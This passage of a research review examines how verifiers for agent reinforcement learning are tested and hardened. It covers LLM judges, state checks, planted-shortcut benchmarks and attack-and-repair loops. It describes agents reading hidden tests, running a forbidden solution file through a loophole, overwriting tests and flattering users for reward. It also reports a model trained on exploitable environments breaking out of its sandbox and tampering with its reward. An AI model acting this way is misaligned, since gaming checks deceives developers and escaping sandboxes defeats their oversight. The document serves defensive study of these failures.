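Researchers can also compare verifiers with human judgment, without training agents. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people assess 120 completed attempts at desktop tasks, then scored the same attempts with code and with an LLM judge, using the same checklist for both. The code agreed with the human verdict on 113 of the 120, and the LLM judge agreed with it on 95.

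The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the relevant steps, then examined the screenshots from those steps and could ask for more. But some mistakes are almost invisible in a screenshot. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, format the wrong selection, edit a field in a partly closed panel, or produce terminal output that has scrolled out of view. The code instead read cell and file contents directly.

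The judge agreed with people on 92.2% of individual checklist items, and the code agreed with them on 97.3%. A task has about seven items on average, and one wrong item can change the verdict for the whole task, so a difference of 5 points per item became a difference of 15 points per task.

The code reached this accuracy only after an LLM helped find its errors. Before the comparison, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and looked for disagreements between the code and an LLM evaluator. They traced 76 to errors in the code and repaired 68 of them automatically. The repairs raised the code's agreement with the human assessments of 120 attempts from 85.2% to 94.1%. Without them, the code would have been only about 6 points ahead of the judge. The benchmark also leaves out 17 tasks that code could not check fully, such as those that depend on whether an arrow visibly connects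 two boxes.

Wei and colleagues didn't train an agent on these rewards, and high agreement with people on ordinary attempts doesn't guarantee that a verifier will stay accurate during training. Suppose the shop's state check wrongly passes a refund of 0, as it can when it reads only the order's status. If an untrained agent makes this call in one attempt out of 200, a sample of 120 attempts has a 55% chance of containing no example, and the check could then agree with people on every attempt in the sample.

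In a training step with 1,024 attempts, the same agent would make the call about five times. The check accepts the empty refund every time, and GRPO strongly reinforces it when the other attempts in the group fail. A judge that makes more mistakes could be harder to exploit if those mistakes are unpredictable.

A test set also becomes outdated as the policy changes. WebRL, a method for training web agents, addresses this by training its reward model on the policy's own attempts. Even so, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* describes keeping a judge robust during long training as an open challenge.

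### What a decisive experiment would record

To find out why one verifier trains better agents than another, researchers need to know both the reward the policy receives and its true success at every stage of training, with true success measured in a way that doesn't influence training. The invented example below shows why the final score isn't enough.

| | Step 0 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
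| Run A, accepted by the judge | 40% | 60% | 85% |
| Run A, truly successful | 30% | 38% | 33% |
| Run B, accepted by the judge | 40% | 42% | 43% |
| Run B, truly successful | 30% | 32% | 33% |

Both agents finish with a true success rate of 33%. In run A, the policy first learned the task and then learned to fool the judge, so stopping at step 50 would have produced a better agent. In run B, the policy learned slowly and the judge's error rate stayed about the same. Tu and colleagues' explanation for their 2-point difference only works if training went roughly as in run A, but their published scores are consistent with either run.

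Researchers should not measure true success with one of the verifiers they are comparing, because the policy trained on that verifier would have an advantage. In the shop, they could compare the whole database with every acceptable outcome and have people read a sample of the closing messages. They should also count wrongly rejected attempts, since a faulty tool can hold back learning even without reward hacking.

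Tu and colleagues changed the tools and the verifier one at a time, so their results don't show whether a judge works better than a state check when the tools are faulty. A complete design would pair both tested and untested tools with each of the three verifiers, six combinations in all. Every combination should use the same partial-credit scale.

Researchers would also need to repeat each kind of run. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a true difference of 2 points four times out of five takes about 16 runs of each kind. For a difference of 6 points, three or four should be enough. Confirming the benefit of running the tools and tasks beforehand would therefore take fairly little computing, but comparing a judge with a state check would take much more.

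### Planting shortcuts that code can detect

True success is hard to measure when nobody knows which shortcuts an agent might take. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid part of this problem by planting known shortcuts. They wrap an existing environment in code that monitors every action. For each planted shortcut, a function returns 1 if the agent's action uses it and 0 otherwise, so no judge has to interpret the trajectory.

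They first did this with text games, for example by hiding a file that contains the answer. They report how often an agent uses a shortcut and, separately, how often it wins without one. Agents tended to take shortcuts on harder games, so the second number may come from easier games than average and overstate how well agents play.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extended the method to 89 programming and command-line tasks. It put the reference solution and the hidden tests in a folder called "admin" and used a monitor to record any access to the files. The table shows the percentage of attempts that used at least one of these shortcuts under three of the five prompts.

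| Model | No warning | General warning against shortcuts | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 16.3 |

The general warning is the most realistic case, because developers rarely know which shortcut an agent will find. It roughly halved the rate for four models but failed for Gemini. Even under the specific ban, GLM-5.2 ran the solution file, reasoning that the instruction prohibited only reading it.

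These figures are a lower bound on hacking, because the monitor misses any shortcut that the researchers didn't plant. They also don't establish intent to deceive. In one attempt without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) records agents' scores on a public test and a hidden one instead of file access. The agents build statistical models and can see the public score. A planted flaw in the data lets them raise that score without making better predictions, but the hidden test set doesn't have the flaw. On the prediction tasks scored by error size, the median gap between the two scores was 1.005 for attempts that LLM judges labelled as hacking and 0.012 for the rest. The judges had seen both scores, so these figures don't independently confirm their labels, but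 the gap can be measured without a judge.

All three benchmarks test finished models, but the same idea can also be used during training, which Roth and colleagues list as future work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* provides two environments in which Qwen3-4B learns to exploit a planted flaw. In one, it can overwrite the tests that check its code. In the other, part of its reward comes from flattering the user in a medical conversation.

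For the shop, developers could add a tool that marks an order as refunded without paying the customer, and a state check that reads only the status. They could give the judge a comparable weakness, such as accepting any message that quotes a certain confirmation code, and leave that code where an agent can find it. For every attempt, they would record the reward, whether the agent used the shortcut, and whether a hidden check of the whole database passed. These records would show when each policy discovers its shortcut and how often it still completes tasks without it afterwards.

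Making the two weaknesses equally easy to find is difficult. If the agent comes across the spare tool on every task but the confirmation code on only a few, the state check will look worse because of where the developers placed the shortcuts. Planted shortcuts are therefore better for studying how exploitation develops under one verifier than for ranking verifiers. To rank them, researchers would still need to run the hidden check in environments without planted shortcuts.

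## How far can the tests and state checks be trusted?

Language models write most of the code that tests the tools and checks the state, so this code has faults too. The tests can pass a tool that breaks the shop's rules, and the state checks can fail an agent that did its task or pass one that didn't.

### Tests need a known right answer

In software engineering, an oracle is whatever supplies the right answer for a test, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. Crashes need no special oracle, because a tool that crashes on a valid call is wrong whatever its purpose. This is why automatic pipelines repair crashes so easily. But if a tool runs without crashing and records the wrong amount, it is wrong only by some standard of what the amount should have been.

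In a real shop, the owner can set that standard, but in a synthetic environment, a language model invents the shop. The tool, the test and the expected state are usually all based on one written description, so a misunderstanding in the description can make all three wrong in ways that are consistent with each other.

Suppose order 17 has a total of 60.00 and the customer has already received a 20.00 refund for a scratch. `get_order` shows that refund, and a full refund should now pay the remaining 40.00. But the model that wrote the tool schema didn't account for earlier refunds and required only that the amount not exceed the order total.

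| Part | What the language model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `refund_order` rejects only amounts above 60.00 | it accepts 60.00 on top of the earlier 20.00 |
| Test | a refund of 60.00 on this order should add a row and set the status to "refunded" | the tool passes |
| Expected state | the known solution reads the total and refunds it | refunds of 20.00 and 60.00 |

The customer ends up with refunds totalling 80.00 on a 60.00 order. An agent that notices the earlier refund and pays only 40.00 gets a reward of 0, because its final database doesn't match the stored state. If six of eight attempts pay 60.00 and two pay 40.00, GRPO gives the wrong refunds an advantage of +0.58 and the right ones −1.73. An LLM judge that reads the trajectory might notice the overpayment, because its verdict doesn't depend on the stored state. It could also make the same mistake as the model that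 wrote the schema.

ScaleEnv uses separate models to write the tool and the test, which protects against mistakes the models make separately. Suppose each model misreads a rule 5% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, both models misread the rule only 0.25% of the time, and even then they may misread it differently. But if the mistake is in the schema that both models read, the tool will normally pass the test anyway.

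Developers can partly avoid the problem with rules that must hold after every call, such as "the refunds for an order never add up to more than its total". This rule exposes the overpayment without anyone working out the correct result of each call. But someone still has to think of the rule, and a model that left earlier refunds out of the schema may leave them out of the rule too. Documentation of a real service, which ENVFACTORY uses, is a better oracle because the generating model didn't generate it.

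The repair loop in Wang and colleagues' Agent World Model catches only runtime errors. They suggest using another model to look for logical mistakes and having people inspect the environments where resources allow.

### An audit of generated environments

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit a sample of 100 environments to find out how common bugs are. The two models checked environments from both Agent World Model and *EnvScaler*, and estimated how many tasks the bugs made impossible.

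| | Agent World Model, GPT-5.1 | *EnvScaler*, GPT-5.1 | Agent World Model, Claude | *EnvScaler*, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments with bugs | 74% | 88% | 83% | 83% |
| Bugs per environment | 4.13 | 1.82 | 2.70 | 2.21 |
| Blocked tasks | 14.0% | 57.1% | 11.5% | 46.8% |

Both auditors, GPT-5.1 and Claude, found bugs in most of each pipeline's environments. Agent World Model had more bugs per environment, but its environments contain three times as much code. Per thousand lines, GPT-5.1 found 2.1 bugs in Agent World Model and 2.7 in EnvScaler, while Claude found 1.4 and 3.3.

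Most of the bugs in Agent World Model's environments would rarely affect a sensible agent. The researchers inspected the bugs by hand and attributed 44% to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as a missing value, and 14% to operations that conflict with the database's own rules, such as deleting a customer who still has orders. During training, about 4% of attempts ran into an error in the environment. That figure excludes faults that raise no error, such as the overpayment of 80.00.

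The difference in blocked tasks matters more for training. If every attempt at a blocked task gets the same reward, those attempts give GRPO no training signal. In a training step with 1,024 attempts, about 143 would be wasted if 14% of tasks were blocked, and about 584 if 57% were. If attempts at blocked tasks can earn partial credit, GRPO may instead reinforce the ones that came closest to a result no agent can reach.

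These figures may be unreliable because the auditors were language models, and Wang and colleagues were rating a competitor's environments alongside their own. GPT-5 also wrote Agent World Model's environments, so the closely related GPT-5.1 may have missed mistakes that it would also make. The two auditors sometimes disagreed widely. On a 1-to-5 scale for whether the tools cover everything the tasks need, GPT-5.1 gave Agent World Model 3.65 and Claude gave it 4.98.

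Strong agents' failure rates on easy tasks provide a rough check. On Agent World Model tasks that need only one to three tool calls, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each failed 15.2% of the time. This is close to the auditors' estimate that 11.5 to 14% of all tasks are blocked, although the agents must have caused some of these failures themselves. There are no similar figures for *EnvScaler*. The agent trained in its environments did better on τ²-bench than Wang and colleagues' agent, so either the estimate of about half is too high or a model can learn a lot from the remaining tasks.

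Changing the model that writes the environments didn't eliminate bugs. Wang and colleagues found them in 83% of the environments written by GPT-5, 89% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 100% of those written by the open model Qwen3.5-122B.

### An agent that did nothing

A state check can also give a wrong verdict even when every tool works. The best-known case is in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that popularised comparing databases. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o that tried to help the customers passed 35% of the airline tasks.

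The designers made some tasks impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. The agent should look up the rules, refuse and leave the database as it is. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so a check of its final state can't distinguish the two.

The check is still useful on such tasks because it gives 0 to an agent that breaks the rules and changes the ticket. But it gives the same reward to a clear refusal and to silence. A policy trained on many such tasks could learn that inaction is a safe choice.

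The result also makes the scores of trained agents harder to interpret. None of the trained 8B agents from ScaleEnv, EnvScaler, Agent World Model and SynthAgent scored above 38.5% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The tasks in the two versions aren't identical, so a do-nothing agent might score differently on the newer one. Still, an agent could gain a few points on airline tasks by becoming more cautious, without getting any better at booking flights.

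Wang and colleagues ran their tests on a later version of τ²-bench that corrects some earlier errors. An agent that does nothing can't pass the benchmark's telecom tasks, because none of them starts out solved. But when the agent should refuse a request, the verifier has to check what the agent told the customer.

τ-bench isn't unusual. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found checks that could misjudge success in seven. The errors go in both directions. In KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, the checks tried too few kinds of input and overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In the browser section of OSWorld, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because the websites had changed, and this lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

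Their checklist includes three requirements for comparing states, each of which applies to the refund task.

| Requirement | In the shop |
|---|---|
| The expected result covers every state that a successful agent could reach | two refunds of 30.00 also return the whole 60.00 |
| The check covers parts of the state that should not change | order 18 is still there |
| A trivial change, or no change, is not enough to pass | an agent that does nothing gets 0 |

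The third requirement is the easiest to test, since developers only have to run an agent that does nothing on every task and check any tasks it passes. Zhu and colleagues also recommend using an automatic solver to prove that each task can be done, and looking closely at surprising results. For example, agents may always fail a task that looks easy because it is impossible, or succeed only on the hard tasks because they have found a shortcut.

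### Correct answers that rules reject

The best measurements of false negatives come from mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three widely used rule-based checkers on questions from four training datasets. It used GPT-4o's verdicts as the ground truth, and these agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000 answers (kappa = 0.93).

When the checkers accepted an answer from a strong reasoning model, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset, often because they failed to match equivalent expressions such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". On general science questions, where answers vary more, one of the best checkers rejected 53% of the correct answers.

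The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems whose answers can take more complicated forms. GRPO makes the problem worse. If all eight answers to a question are correct and the checker rejects one for its format, the rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. If only two of the eight are correct and the checker rejects one of them, the rejected answer gets only −0.38. False negatives therefore do the most damage on tasks the model has nearly mastered, and false positives on tasks it almost never solves.

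To measure the effect on training, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B once with rules alone and once with a hybrid verifier, in which a small language model rechecked every answer the rules rejected. At the best point of each run, the model trained with rules alone averaged 55.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, and the one trained with the hybrid verifier averaged 57.3. Training for longer didn't close the gap. The hybrid verifier added about 26% to the training time.

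A second reader also brings back the weaknesses of an LLM judge. The policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned version of the small model after about 450 steps, and the best average with that version was only 55.6. xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, worked better. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's on average throughout training.

These rates don't carry over directly to databases. An order number or an amount normally has one correct form in a table, so comparing them is simpler than comparing formulas. Descriptive text is more like a mathematical answer, since it can be written correctly in several ways. Tasks with several acceptable outcomes also create false negatives. The verifier in *Gaia2*, for example, treats only one set of changes as right. If the expected solution sends a message through the Chats app and the agent uses the Messages app,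 the verifier rejects the attempt, even if the message reaches the same person. Froger and colleagues rely on precise task instructions to prevent such cases.

State checks may also reject correct solutions more often as agents get stronger, because stronger agents will find good solutions that the task's designers didn't foresee. This is an inference from the results in mathematics, and nobody has measured how the false negatives of state checks change as agents improve.

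### Agents told to cheat

An agent can't sway a coded check with a confident message, but it can look for mistakes in the code. The largest test of this is in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work at a command line. Three leading models received each task with an instruction to pass its check without doing the work. The models could not read the check's code.

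The attackers succeeded on 409 of the tasks, or 22%. On Terminal Bench 2.0, which developers often use to compare leading models, they succeeded on 47 of 89. A language model separated cheating from honest solutions, and the researchers found no mistakes when they reviewed the first 49 environments it had flagged for cheating.

These figures show how many checks an agent can cheat if it tries, not how often agents cheat unprompted. They are a lower limit, since a more capable attacker might get past some of the other 1,451 checks. A policy in training may also find a cheat by accident.

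### Repairing checks by attacking them

Zeng and colleagues also built a system that repairs checks automatically. It first moves the check into a sandbox, an isolated environment that the agent cannot reach. After the agent finishes, the system copies only certain files into the sandbox and runs the check there. It identifies these files by running a known solution and recording what changes.

Then two roles take turns. An attacker, which can read the code of the check, tries to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer studies the attack and proposes a repair. The system accepts the repair only after three steps:

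1. A reviewer confirms that the repair doesn't weaken the check or change the task.
2. The repaired check accepts every honest solution in a stored collection.
3. A new agent, which has seen neither the check nor a solution, solves the task and passes.

The attacker then starts again on the repaired check. This continues for up to 15 rounds, or until three attacks in a row fail on a check that the system has already repaired.

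Suppose the shop's faulty tool marks an order as refunded even when the amount is 0, and the state check reads only the order's status. The attacker can pass the check by issuing a refund of 0. The fixer might respond by requiring the refund row to match the known solution exactly, including the note. This blocks the attack, but it also fails an honest solution whose note is worded differently, so the system rejects the repair. A second repair that requires the amount to be 60.00 and ignores the note passes all three steps.

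The system used a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to make the repairs on Terminal Bench, and stronger models then attacked the repaired versions. The table shows the percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts that passed on 102 tasks, with three attempts per task in each column.

| State of the check | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with known methods as hints | Attacks by an agent that can read the check |
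|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| In its own sandbox | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| After the repairs | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

The sandbox stopped most of the publicly known attacks and more than half of those made without hints. But it made almost no difference against an attacker that could read the check. Such an attacker doesn't need to tamper with anything, because it can see which wrong results the check will accept. Only the rounds of attack and repair reduced this attacker's success rate, which was still 63.1% at the end. At least one of its three attempts succeeded on 71.6% of the tasks.

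A policy in training normally can't read its check either, as in the 12.1% result, but over thousands of attempts it can learn from its rewards what the check accepts. Its situation is therefore somewhere between having access to the check and not having it. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on reinforcement learning to future work.

The results were weaker on SETA, a set of terminal tasks generated by an automated pipeline, which makes them similar to the environments developers train on. After the repairs, Claude Opus 5's success rate at cheating fell from 90.1% to 35.1% without hints, and from 98.9% to 74.2% with access to the check. Its honest attempts passed 90.3% of the time, down from 95.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate fell by 8 points. Some of the repaired checks had probably become too strict.

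The main risk of making a check harder to cheat is that it can also reject good solutions. On Terminal Bench, without any of the three acceptance steps, attackers that could read the check succeeded less often, at 57.5%, but honest attempts passed only 71.2% of the time. A developer who looked only at the attacks would have preferred these checks, although they rejected many more good solutions.

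Replaying stored solutions isn't enough either, because it tests a repair only against solutions someone has already found. In one case, a repair accepted all 11 stored solutions to a task but rejected a new one that needed an extra file. The third step caught the mistake, and the fixer corrected it.

Repairing the checks cost an estimated $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench and $1.65 on SETA, not counting some calls to judges and reviewers. At the SETA rate, repairing Agent World Model's 10,000 checking functions would cost about $16,500. A large developer could afford that, but it is around 75 times the cost of writing the functions.

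### Why database tools leave fewer openings

An agent at a terminal can create files, install software and run its own programs, sometimes on the same machine that later runs the check, so it can interfere with the check itself. An agent in the shop can only call its tools. Each call passes through code that the agent can't change, and the check reads the database after the agent has stopped.

Database environments of this kind should therefore have much of the protection that Zeng and colleagues had to add with a separate sandbox. This is an inference, because they attacked only terminal and programming tasks. The protection also depends on the tools, since a tool that runs any database command the agent writes, or opens files on the server, would reintroduce many of the vulnerabilities.

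Even after separation, 96.1% of Claude Opus 5's attacks succeeded when it could read the check, largely because the checks accepted wrong results. State checks can also accept wrong results. *EnvScaler*'s checks cover only the listed conditions, some tools let the agent fill in the field that the check reads, and a faulty tool may record a refund that never took place. Procedural tool testing can remove only the last of these faults.

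Developers could measure the remaining risk by repeating the audit on generated database environments. They would tell a strong agent to earn the reward without doing the task, then have people examine each success. Nobody appears to have published such an audit, so the share of exploitable state checks in systems like ScaleEnv and Agent World Model is unknown.

### Testing the verifier itself

Developers can test a verifier much as they test a tool, by giving it attempts for which they already know the right verdict. Froger and colleagues did this for *Gaia2* by altering correct solutions. The verifier should accept the solutions that are still correct after the change and reject those that the change made wrong.

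The table applies the method to the original refund task, in which order 17 has had no earlier refund.

| Altered solution | Right verdict | Fault that a wrong verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up order 18 first | accept | the check penalises harmless lookups |
| Writes a different but accurate note | accept | the check compares text too strictly |
| Refunds 50.00 | reject | the check ignores the amount |
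| Refunds order 18 instead | reject | the check ignores the order number |
| Makes the right refund, then deletes order 18 | reject | the check misses unwanted changes |
| Makes no calls | reject | the check passes an agent that does nothing |

Code can create and run thousands of such cases at almost no cost, so developers can repeat them whenever they change the verifier.

The method depends on the starting solution being correct. In the example with the earlier refund of 20.00, the known solution pays 60.00 when it should pay 40.00. An altered version that pays 40.00 would be labelled "wrong", and the verifier would pass its test by rejecting the only correct attempt. Altered solutions can therefore show whether a check does what its author intended, but not whether the author intended the right thing.

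Froger and colleagues also note that the altered solutions cover only behaviour that someone anticipated, and that they may not resemble what real agents do. The policy that learned to fool an early version of their verifier did so with messages unlike any ordinary answer. Because of these limits, they also tested the verifier on the 450 hand-labelled attempts by real agents.

The verifier's accuracy on the same attempts also depends on which language model judges the free text. With Llama 3.3 70B, the model its prompts were written for, the verifier accepted 95% of the successful attempts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7, it accepted 89%. So even where code makes most of the decisions, replacing the model can more than double the share of successful attempts that are wrongly rejected, here from 5% to 11%, and developers need to repeat the comparison each time they change the model.

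### Flawed environments at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that flawed environments led the company to discard three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. Anthropic had seen signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to raise a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments before continuing training.

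By that spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. During that month it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, and returned them to use only after repairing them. The company doesn't say how many of the flagged environments used code to decide the reward and how many used a language model, so the figure doesn't show which kind of verifier is more reliable.

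In some cases, automated monitors correctly flagged an environment, but human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false alarm and the environment stayed in training.

Anthropic also tested whether such flaws affect a model's behavior outside the tasks that contain them. It trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited during training or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to complete its task. It would also tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of the company's public models didn't misbehave as much.

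All 80 environments in the experiment were flawed, so it doesn't show what happens when only one in ten or one in a hundred is. Another limitation is that a language model simulated the results of every tool call. Still, the experiment suggests that the harm from a bad check can go beyond wasted attempts at one task, because the model may learn to cheat and then also cheat in situations unrelated to the original environment.

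In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had renewed its efforts to repair or remove such environments and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.
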